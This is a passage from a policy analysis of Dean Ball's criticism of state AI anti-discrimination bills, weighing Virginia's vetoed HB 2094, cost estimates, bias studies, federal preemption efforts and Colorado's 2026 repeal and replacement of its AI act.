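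But the borrowed passage releases businesses from duties, and Virginia copied it without two of the EU Act's limits. The Act exempts a system that detects patterns only if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act also treats a system on its high-risk list as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, as a program that ranks résumés does. Without that rule, the program's developer could have argued in Virginia that ranking was only a "preparatory task" for the recruiter who makes the choice.

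The laws differ more in what surrounds the exemption.

| | EU AI Act | HB 2094 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Several, including social scoring and most inference of workers' emotions | None |
| Before a high-risk system goes on sale | Developer checks it against detailed legal requirements and usually registers it in a public database | Developer prepares documentation for the deployer |
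| General-purpose models | Separate duties for their developers | No separate duties |
| Who writes an impact assessment | Mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance | Every covered deployer |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $10,000 per willful violation, plus costs |

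Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed* describes the Virginia bill and the Colorado law as less burdensome than the EU's AI law, and Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* agrees that the EU's rules are stricter. They are stricter overall, but impact assessments are an exception that Ball could have cited and did not. He wrote that European deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. HB 2094 would have required covered employers to write an impact assessment, whereas most private employers in Europe do not have to write the fundamental rights assessment, although privacy law often requires a related one.

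### What the bill would have cost

Ball had no cost estimate for the state bills, so he used one for the EU's AI Act. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, had calculated that the act could add as much as 17 percent to a company's spending on AI. Ball gave 5 to 15 percent as the more typical range and thought costs of that size would make the state bills among the most significant technology laws of his lifetime.

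The 17 percent figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the European Commission in 2021. They took an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting each requirement the Commission was considering. The total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost. This assumes that the developer does none of the required work already, so a company that already tests its software and keeps records would pay less.

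More importantly, the percentage applies only to high-risk systems. The Commission's impact assessment, which drew on the study, estimated that between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. Ball gives the same range as the normal compliance cost, so he may have mistaken a share of systems for a share of spending. For a company that spends $1 million on AI, including $100,000 on a hiring system, a 17 percent surcharge would be $17,000 on the hiring system alone, but $170,000 on all its AI spending.

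The European costs also do not apply directly to Virginia. Human oversight and technical robustness made up about €18,500 of the €29,277. HB 2094 did not require a deployer to put a person in charge of a system, and it required descriptions of performance without setting a level of accuracy. But Renda and colleagues estimated a developer's costs, while much of Virginia's paperwork fell on deployers. A firm that pays $2,000 a year for screening software could easily spend more than that on a lawyer to write the assessment. Ball's concern about cost is most convincing for such a firm, and the 17 percent figure does not include this kind of expense.

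Ball warned that the costs might be higher than estimated, because the study predated ChatGPT and businesses now use one model for many purposes. HB 2094 limited that problem by covering only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them, and by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems. Ball asks whether an employer who filters résumés with ChatGPT would fall under these bills, and answers "Maybe!" Under HB 2094, the employer probably would not have been covered, at least if they then read the applications.

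### Evidence of harm

Ball weighed this against two kinds of harm, one of which was false arrest. The Washington Post had found eight people whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match, and Ball compared that number with "thousands of arrests." Prosecutors dropped the charges in all eight cases. But the count includes only known cases, and police seldom disclose that they used the software, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

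His other example came from health care, and he conceded that it was "quite damning." In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software ranked patients by how much their treatment would probably cost, as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of those referred from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the developer to make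 the software predict health as well as cost, which cut the bias by 84 percent.

Ball calls this a poorly designed system and asks whether it justifies applying the AI Act to the American economy. A supporter could answer that it is an excellent argument for testing. Patients and doctors could not see the flaw, researchers found it only because they had unusual access to the data, and the repair was simple.

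Neither example is much help in judging HB 2094, however, because the bill would not have covered the police and probably would not have covered the hospital. It excluded government bodies. It also exempted hospitals and other providers covered by federal health privacy law when their AI did administrative work or made recommendations that took effect only if a clinician acted on them. Ball treated the two cases as the harm the bill was meant to prevent, when he could have argued that it would do little good because it missed the worst cases he knew of.

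Hiring is a fairer test. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores, and gave Black men lower scores than white men of the same background. The differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

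Ball reasonably asks for a comparison with humans here, and it partly favors him. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The experiments measured different outcomes, but they give no reason to think that the models were much worse than recruiters. However, employers that use the same program may all reject the same person, whereas prejudices vary from one recruiter to another.

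Human review may not correct for biased AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favored one race, participants followed them up to 90 percent of the time. Under one reading of "principal basis," HB 2094 would not have covered a company that used this kind of human review.

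### Whether existing law was enough

Ball pointed out that discrimination by software was already illegal. He argued that if testing missed a problem, the state or the victim could use civil rights and consumer protection law after the fact.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of that argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The rulings support Ball because they let a claim under a decades-old statute proceed against a software developer without any AI law, though neither found that the software discriminated.

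Mobley could show a court a pattern only after well over a hundred rejections, and only because he could identify a common supplier. He also had to rely on disparate impact, because he had no evidence that Workday intended to exclude anyone.

On April 23, 2025, ten weeks after Ball's essay, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. The order could not repeal the employment statute, so workers can still sue on their own, but they now have much less federal help than when Ball relied on "existing law." He could not have known this in February, but it weakens the argument for relying on enforcement after harm occurs.

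### Maldonado and EPIC

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican in his last year in office, had already issued an executive order on AI and appointed a task force. Maldonado welcomed the task force but wanted requirements that "don't expire depending on who's in office," according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). Neither the executive order nor her bill could replace the other, because the order governed state agencies and the bill governed businesses.

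Supporters thought the bill made compliance predictable. Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, an AI policy nonprofit, praised it for naming standards that businesses could follow, according to IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. One was the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A company that followed it would have a presumption in its favor. Cappio conceded that the bill might put too much of the work on deployers but considered their duties reasonable in practice.

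Maldonado described her task as balancing "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed," Pluribus News reported. Most of the concessions went to business. The January committee draft would have required deployers to pass an independent audit before they could claim the presumption of reasonable care, and to publish the results of their latest impact assessment. Both requirements were gone by the final vote.

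Consumer groups thought the bill had been left too weak. In *VA letter on HB 2094* (2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), several told senators that they supported the bill's goal but opposed its text unless the Senate amended it. After the veto, EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill's shortcomings serious enough to make it "almost meaningless in practice."

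The exemptions support much of this. The bill listed nine kinds of decision, but insurance was largely excluded because insurers under state supervision were exempt. Lending was mostly excluded too, because a bank satisfied the bill if any regulator's published guidance on high-risk AI applied to it. Maldonado's original text had required that guidance to be equally strict. The health care exemptions were broad. Parole and marital status remained on the list, but public authorities make those decisions, and the bill did not cover them. That left access to jobs, housing, education and legal services. Even there, a rejected person could demand reasons and an appeal only if the decision used personal data she had not supplied herself, so an applicant whom software rejected based on her own résumé would have had no right to learn why.

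Calling HB 2094 "almost meaningless" slightly overstates the case. A large landlord that let software reject tenants automatically would have had to assess the software for discrimination and tell applicants about it, which Virginia did not otherwise require. But EPIC's reading is hard to reconcile with Ball's. If most companies could avoid the bill by adding a human reviewer, the bill could not also have raised their AI spending by 17 percent.

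### Youngkin's veto

Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. In *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), he wrote that the bill would undo progress in attracting startups and technology jobs, and that its "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry. He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers. He also objected to the "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments."

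Youngkin's point about small firms is the best supported by the bill's text, which exempted banks and insurers but not ten-person companies. He offered no evidence for his claim that the bill would set back Virginia's whole economy, and his statement didn't estimate what compliance would cost.

Many readers may think otherwise, because coverage soon linked a figure of "nearly $30 million" to the veto. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) placed the figure between two descriptions of Youngkin's reasons, as if it were his. Another legal alert from the same day, National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), credited it to unnamed "industry analysts."

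The number may have a misplaced decimal point. CIO Dive reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had published an estimate of $290 million in February. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, repeated that figure five days before the veto in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), where he also valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. He did not explain the calculation, but 17 percent of $1.71 billion is $290.7 million. If the Chamber calculated its estimate that way, it applied the European worst case for a high-risk system to the state's entire AI industry, including the large part that HB 2094 did not cover.

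Ball had opposed the bill, and Youngkin made two of the same arguments, citing compliance burdens and existing law. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, far more than the bill had ever won. The House sustained the veto on April 2.

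## What influence the critique had

One document links Ball's critique to Youngkin's veto. On February 20, 2025, the day HB 2094 cleared the legislature, Adam Thierer and Robert Melvin of the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, wrote to the governor urging him to veto it. They argued that the bill "essentially builds on the failed regulatory model" of the European Union. A footnote to that sentence cites Ball's essay "The EU AI Act is Coming to America," published a week earlier.

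Other writers repeated the sentence without the footnote. The Washington Examiner quoted it in March and did not mention Ball. After the veto, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, quoted it to disagree with it. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* calls the bill's similarities to the EU's AI Act "superficial" and gives the example of a company that develops ten high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, all ten would have to meet technical requirements such as accuracy and cybersecurity, while HB 2094 placed duties only on the company. CSIS agreed with Ball that there was some copying, and thought Virginia's drafters had "cribbed" the European rules on labeling AI-generated content.

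Ball's work also reached people who follow AI policy. Fortune quoted him on the Texas bill. Timothy B. Lee, who hosted a podcast with Ball, sent the February essay to his readers and wrote that this could be "the most important AI policy fight of 2025." A reader commented on Hyperdimensional that the essay had prompted a BillTrack50 article with a map of the bills. None of this shows that a legislator or governor acted differently because of him.

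### Other explanations for the veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094 a day before R Street did. It complained that the bill, unlike Virginia's privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief, and that legislators had not checked whether existing law, such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, already covered the harms. The text of its letter does not mention Ball or Europe.

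| Argument against HB 2094 | Ball's essay, February 13 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, February 19 | R Street Institute, February 20 | Youngkin's veto, March 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law already covers the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance is too burdensome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small firms would suffer most | Only notes that some states exempt them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bill follows the EU's model | Yes | No | Yes, citing Ball | No |

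Youngkin's reasons don't include the one argument that R Street credited to Ball. Everyone in the table made the arguments that Youngkin did share with Ball, so we can't tell from them where Youngkin got them. His point about small firms is closer to the Chamber's letter than to Ball's essay.

R Street had also opposed the bill before Ball published his February essay. Thierer testified against it on January 27, calling its approach "heavy-handed, top-down, paperwork-intensive." Ball's earlier essays on impact assessments and Texas were out by then and might have influenced the testimony, but the letter cites only the February essay.

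Youngkin also had political reasons for a veto. Signing HB 2094 would have put him, a Republican governor, openly at odds with a new Republican administration. President Trump had signed an order in January on removing barriers to AI, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on February 11 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry." R Street gave both more space than it gave Ball.

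Other governors had reached similar conclusions before Ball published his first extended objection. In the spring of 2024, Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's bill and Polis complained about Colorado's. Youngkin would probably have vetoed HB 2094 even if Ball had never written about it.

In Texas the overlap between Ball's criticisms and the changes to the bill is greater, but there is less documentation. Capriglione deleted the ban on inferring emotions within two months of Ball's attack on it, and HB 149 later dropped the impact assessments and made disparate impact alone insufficient to prove intent. Ball also made his case on the podcast From the New World, which titled the episode *DEI Comes for AI in Texas*, a framing likely to appeal to Republicans. But Capriglione had sent his first draft to many stakeholders, and he afterwards credited "listening to industry." A legislator's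 remark or a memo citing Ball would be much better evidence of his influence than the timing. The overlap shows that Ball had identified politically vulnerable provisions, but not that he caused their removal.

### Ball's work in the White House

Ball's part in federal policy is easier to document. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025, about three weeks after the veto, and announced on August 11 that he had left, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. Between those dates, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, its main statement of AI policy. Ball's *Biography* describes him as the plan's "primary staff drafter." An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, called him the plan's main staff writer, and MeriTalk credited him with a large role in it.

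The plan recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, though it accepted that states could pass prudent ones. This is close to Ball's view, but his authorship doesn't prove the idea was his, because a staff drafter also writes down what his superiors have decided.

In *Be It Enacted*, a later essay proposing a federal law, Ball also wrote that he and colleagues had worked to draft Trump's July 2025 order on "Woke AI." That order concerned AI in the federal government and did not restrict state laws.

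### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the provision from a budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. Ball was working in the White House at the time, but that doesn't establish that he was involved in the proposal. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

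Trump then acted alone, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025, four months after Ball's departure. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband money to states that have them. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025), called the order consistent with the Action Plan's deregulatory priorities, which is at most an indirect link to Ball.

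The order cites Colorado's law as its example of a bad state law, warning that the ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. Like Ball, the order omits the word "unlawful," which limits Colorado's definition, but anyone who dislikes disparate impact could make the same mistake without having read Ball. The order's main complaint also differs from Ball's in February 2025, when he objected chiefly to paperwork and cost. Its concern about false results is closer to his prediction that the Texas bill would lead companies to censor their models.

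The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but only Congress or a court can override a state law. EPIC has made this point against each federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). In the order, the president asks for a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

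Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws by early December 2026. The White House sent it a three-page framework in March. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) observed that members of the new Congress wanted heavier regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto.

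### How Ball's view developed

Ball warned in February 2025 that federal preemption would become harder if the state bills passed, because members of Congress would protect their own states' laws. Most of the bills failed, and preemption proved very hard anyway. Polis, governor of the only state to enact the full design, even supported the ten-year moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

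A reply under the February essay, apparently by Ball, said preemption needed 60 Senate votes and "some plausible national policy to preempt with." Ball tried to supply that policy in *Be It Enacted*, which he wrote after leaving government. His bill would have stopped states for three years from enacting AI laws on algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing, disclosure and mental health. In exchange, it would have required the largest AI developers to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks, and developers of widely used models to publish how they intend those models to behave. Civil rights and consumer protection laws that apply to everyone would have stayed in force.

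This was more moderate than the ten-year moratorium, and it showed that Ball had changed his mind about liability. In the February essay, he counted negligence liability among the bills' costs. Now he argued that existing common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, would probably serve the country well for the next few years. He still opposed new liability statutes, so the two positions are compatible, but he had come to see lawsuits over actual harm as part of the solution.

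The proposal fits poorly with Ball's main objection to the state bills, which was the paperwork they would create for ordinary businesses. He explained that it would preempt only laws that apply to AI developers, and that states could still regulate how schools or mental health professionals use AI. By the same reasoning, a state could still have required an employer to write an impact assessment for its hiring software.

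The Obernolte–Trahan draft has the same three-year limit as Ball's proposal. Unless someone involved says otherwise, that is a coincidence, since three years is an obvious compromise after a ten-year limit had failed.

In 2026 Ball turned to the danger of federal control over the most advanced models. That June, Trump signed an order creating an officially voluntary testing program for them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that the order actually created an involuntary licensing system. He pointed out that the administration had since revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model.

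By then, Ball had announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team working on the company's policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). His essays on the state bills predate that job by more than a year, but he now works for a company that such laws would regulate. His standing with the administration had also fallen. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official publicly insulted him in July in an argument over Chinese AI models. It would be a mistake to attribute later White House policy to him, whatever influence he had in 2025.

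### Colorado's retreat

Colorado never put its 2024 act into effect. A state task force spent months looking for ways to simplify it and reported in January 2025 that stakeholders agreed only on "relatively minor" changes. They remained in "firm disagreement" over the definition of "substantial factor." Ball concluded, largely correctly, that Colorado did not know how to implement its own law. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite that year and delayed the act to June 30, 2026, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* recounts.

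Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to have the act declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Less than three weeks later, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the act.

The new law drops the impact assessments and the risk management programs. It also drops the separate standard for algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing anti-discrimination law, according to MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate*. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's training data and limitations, and deployers must still notify people when software helps decide something important about them. After an unfavorable decision, a person can correct wrong data and in some cases ask for human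 review. EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and does not let individuals sue. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

These are close to the changes Ball would have wanted, but Colorado had other reasons to make them. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent (Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). He also told CBS News that the first law had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The lawsuit, federal pressure and a governor who had disliked the act since he signed it also contributed,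 so little of the change can be attributed to Ball's newsletter.

### The civil rights case for state law

Civil rights groups have continued to argue for state action. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its education fund, includes Damon Hewitt's argument that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable. Another contributor, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, wants employers to test each hiring tool on their own data and monitor it after they start using it, because such software can repeat past discrimination.

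The abandoned impact assessments would have made employers record much of what Burrows recommends. Employers can do it voluntarily, but those most in need of testing may be the least likely to do so. The case for state law has also become stronger since federal agencies pulled back from disparate-impact cases. A rejected applicant who can't afford a lawyer now depends more on her state's attorney general, who can act only under existing state law.

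### Ball's forecast

Ball ended the February essay by predicting that, "absent some kind of major course correction," AI would "within a year or two" be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history. The two years end in February 2027.

Ball wrongly expected this to happen through the discrimination bills. Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094, Texas and Connecticut enacted much narrower laws, and Colorado repealed the law that the other bills were modeled on.

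Regulation grew in other ways. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced by states and 150 enacted, though R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* counts more than 180 enacted in 2025 alone. Many AI laws are minor, but a few are not. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require AI labs to have an independent auditor check their safety practices. If Ball is right about the June order, the federal government has gone further than any of the state bills he criticized, none of which required official approval before a company released a model.

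Ball gave no measure of "most heavily regulated," so the literal claim is hard to settle. AI may already be more heavily regulated than personal computers or the early internet were, because lawmakers wrote few rules specifically for either. But a reader in February 2025 would have taken him to mean that businesses across the country would soon be writing impact assessments, and that did not happen. Ball could reply that the veto and the repeal were the course correction he had allowed for, in which case the forecast was never tested.
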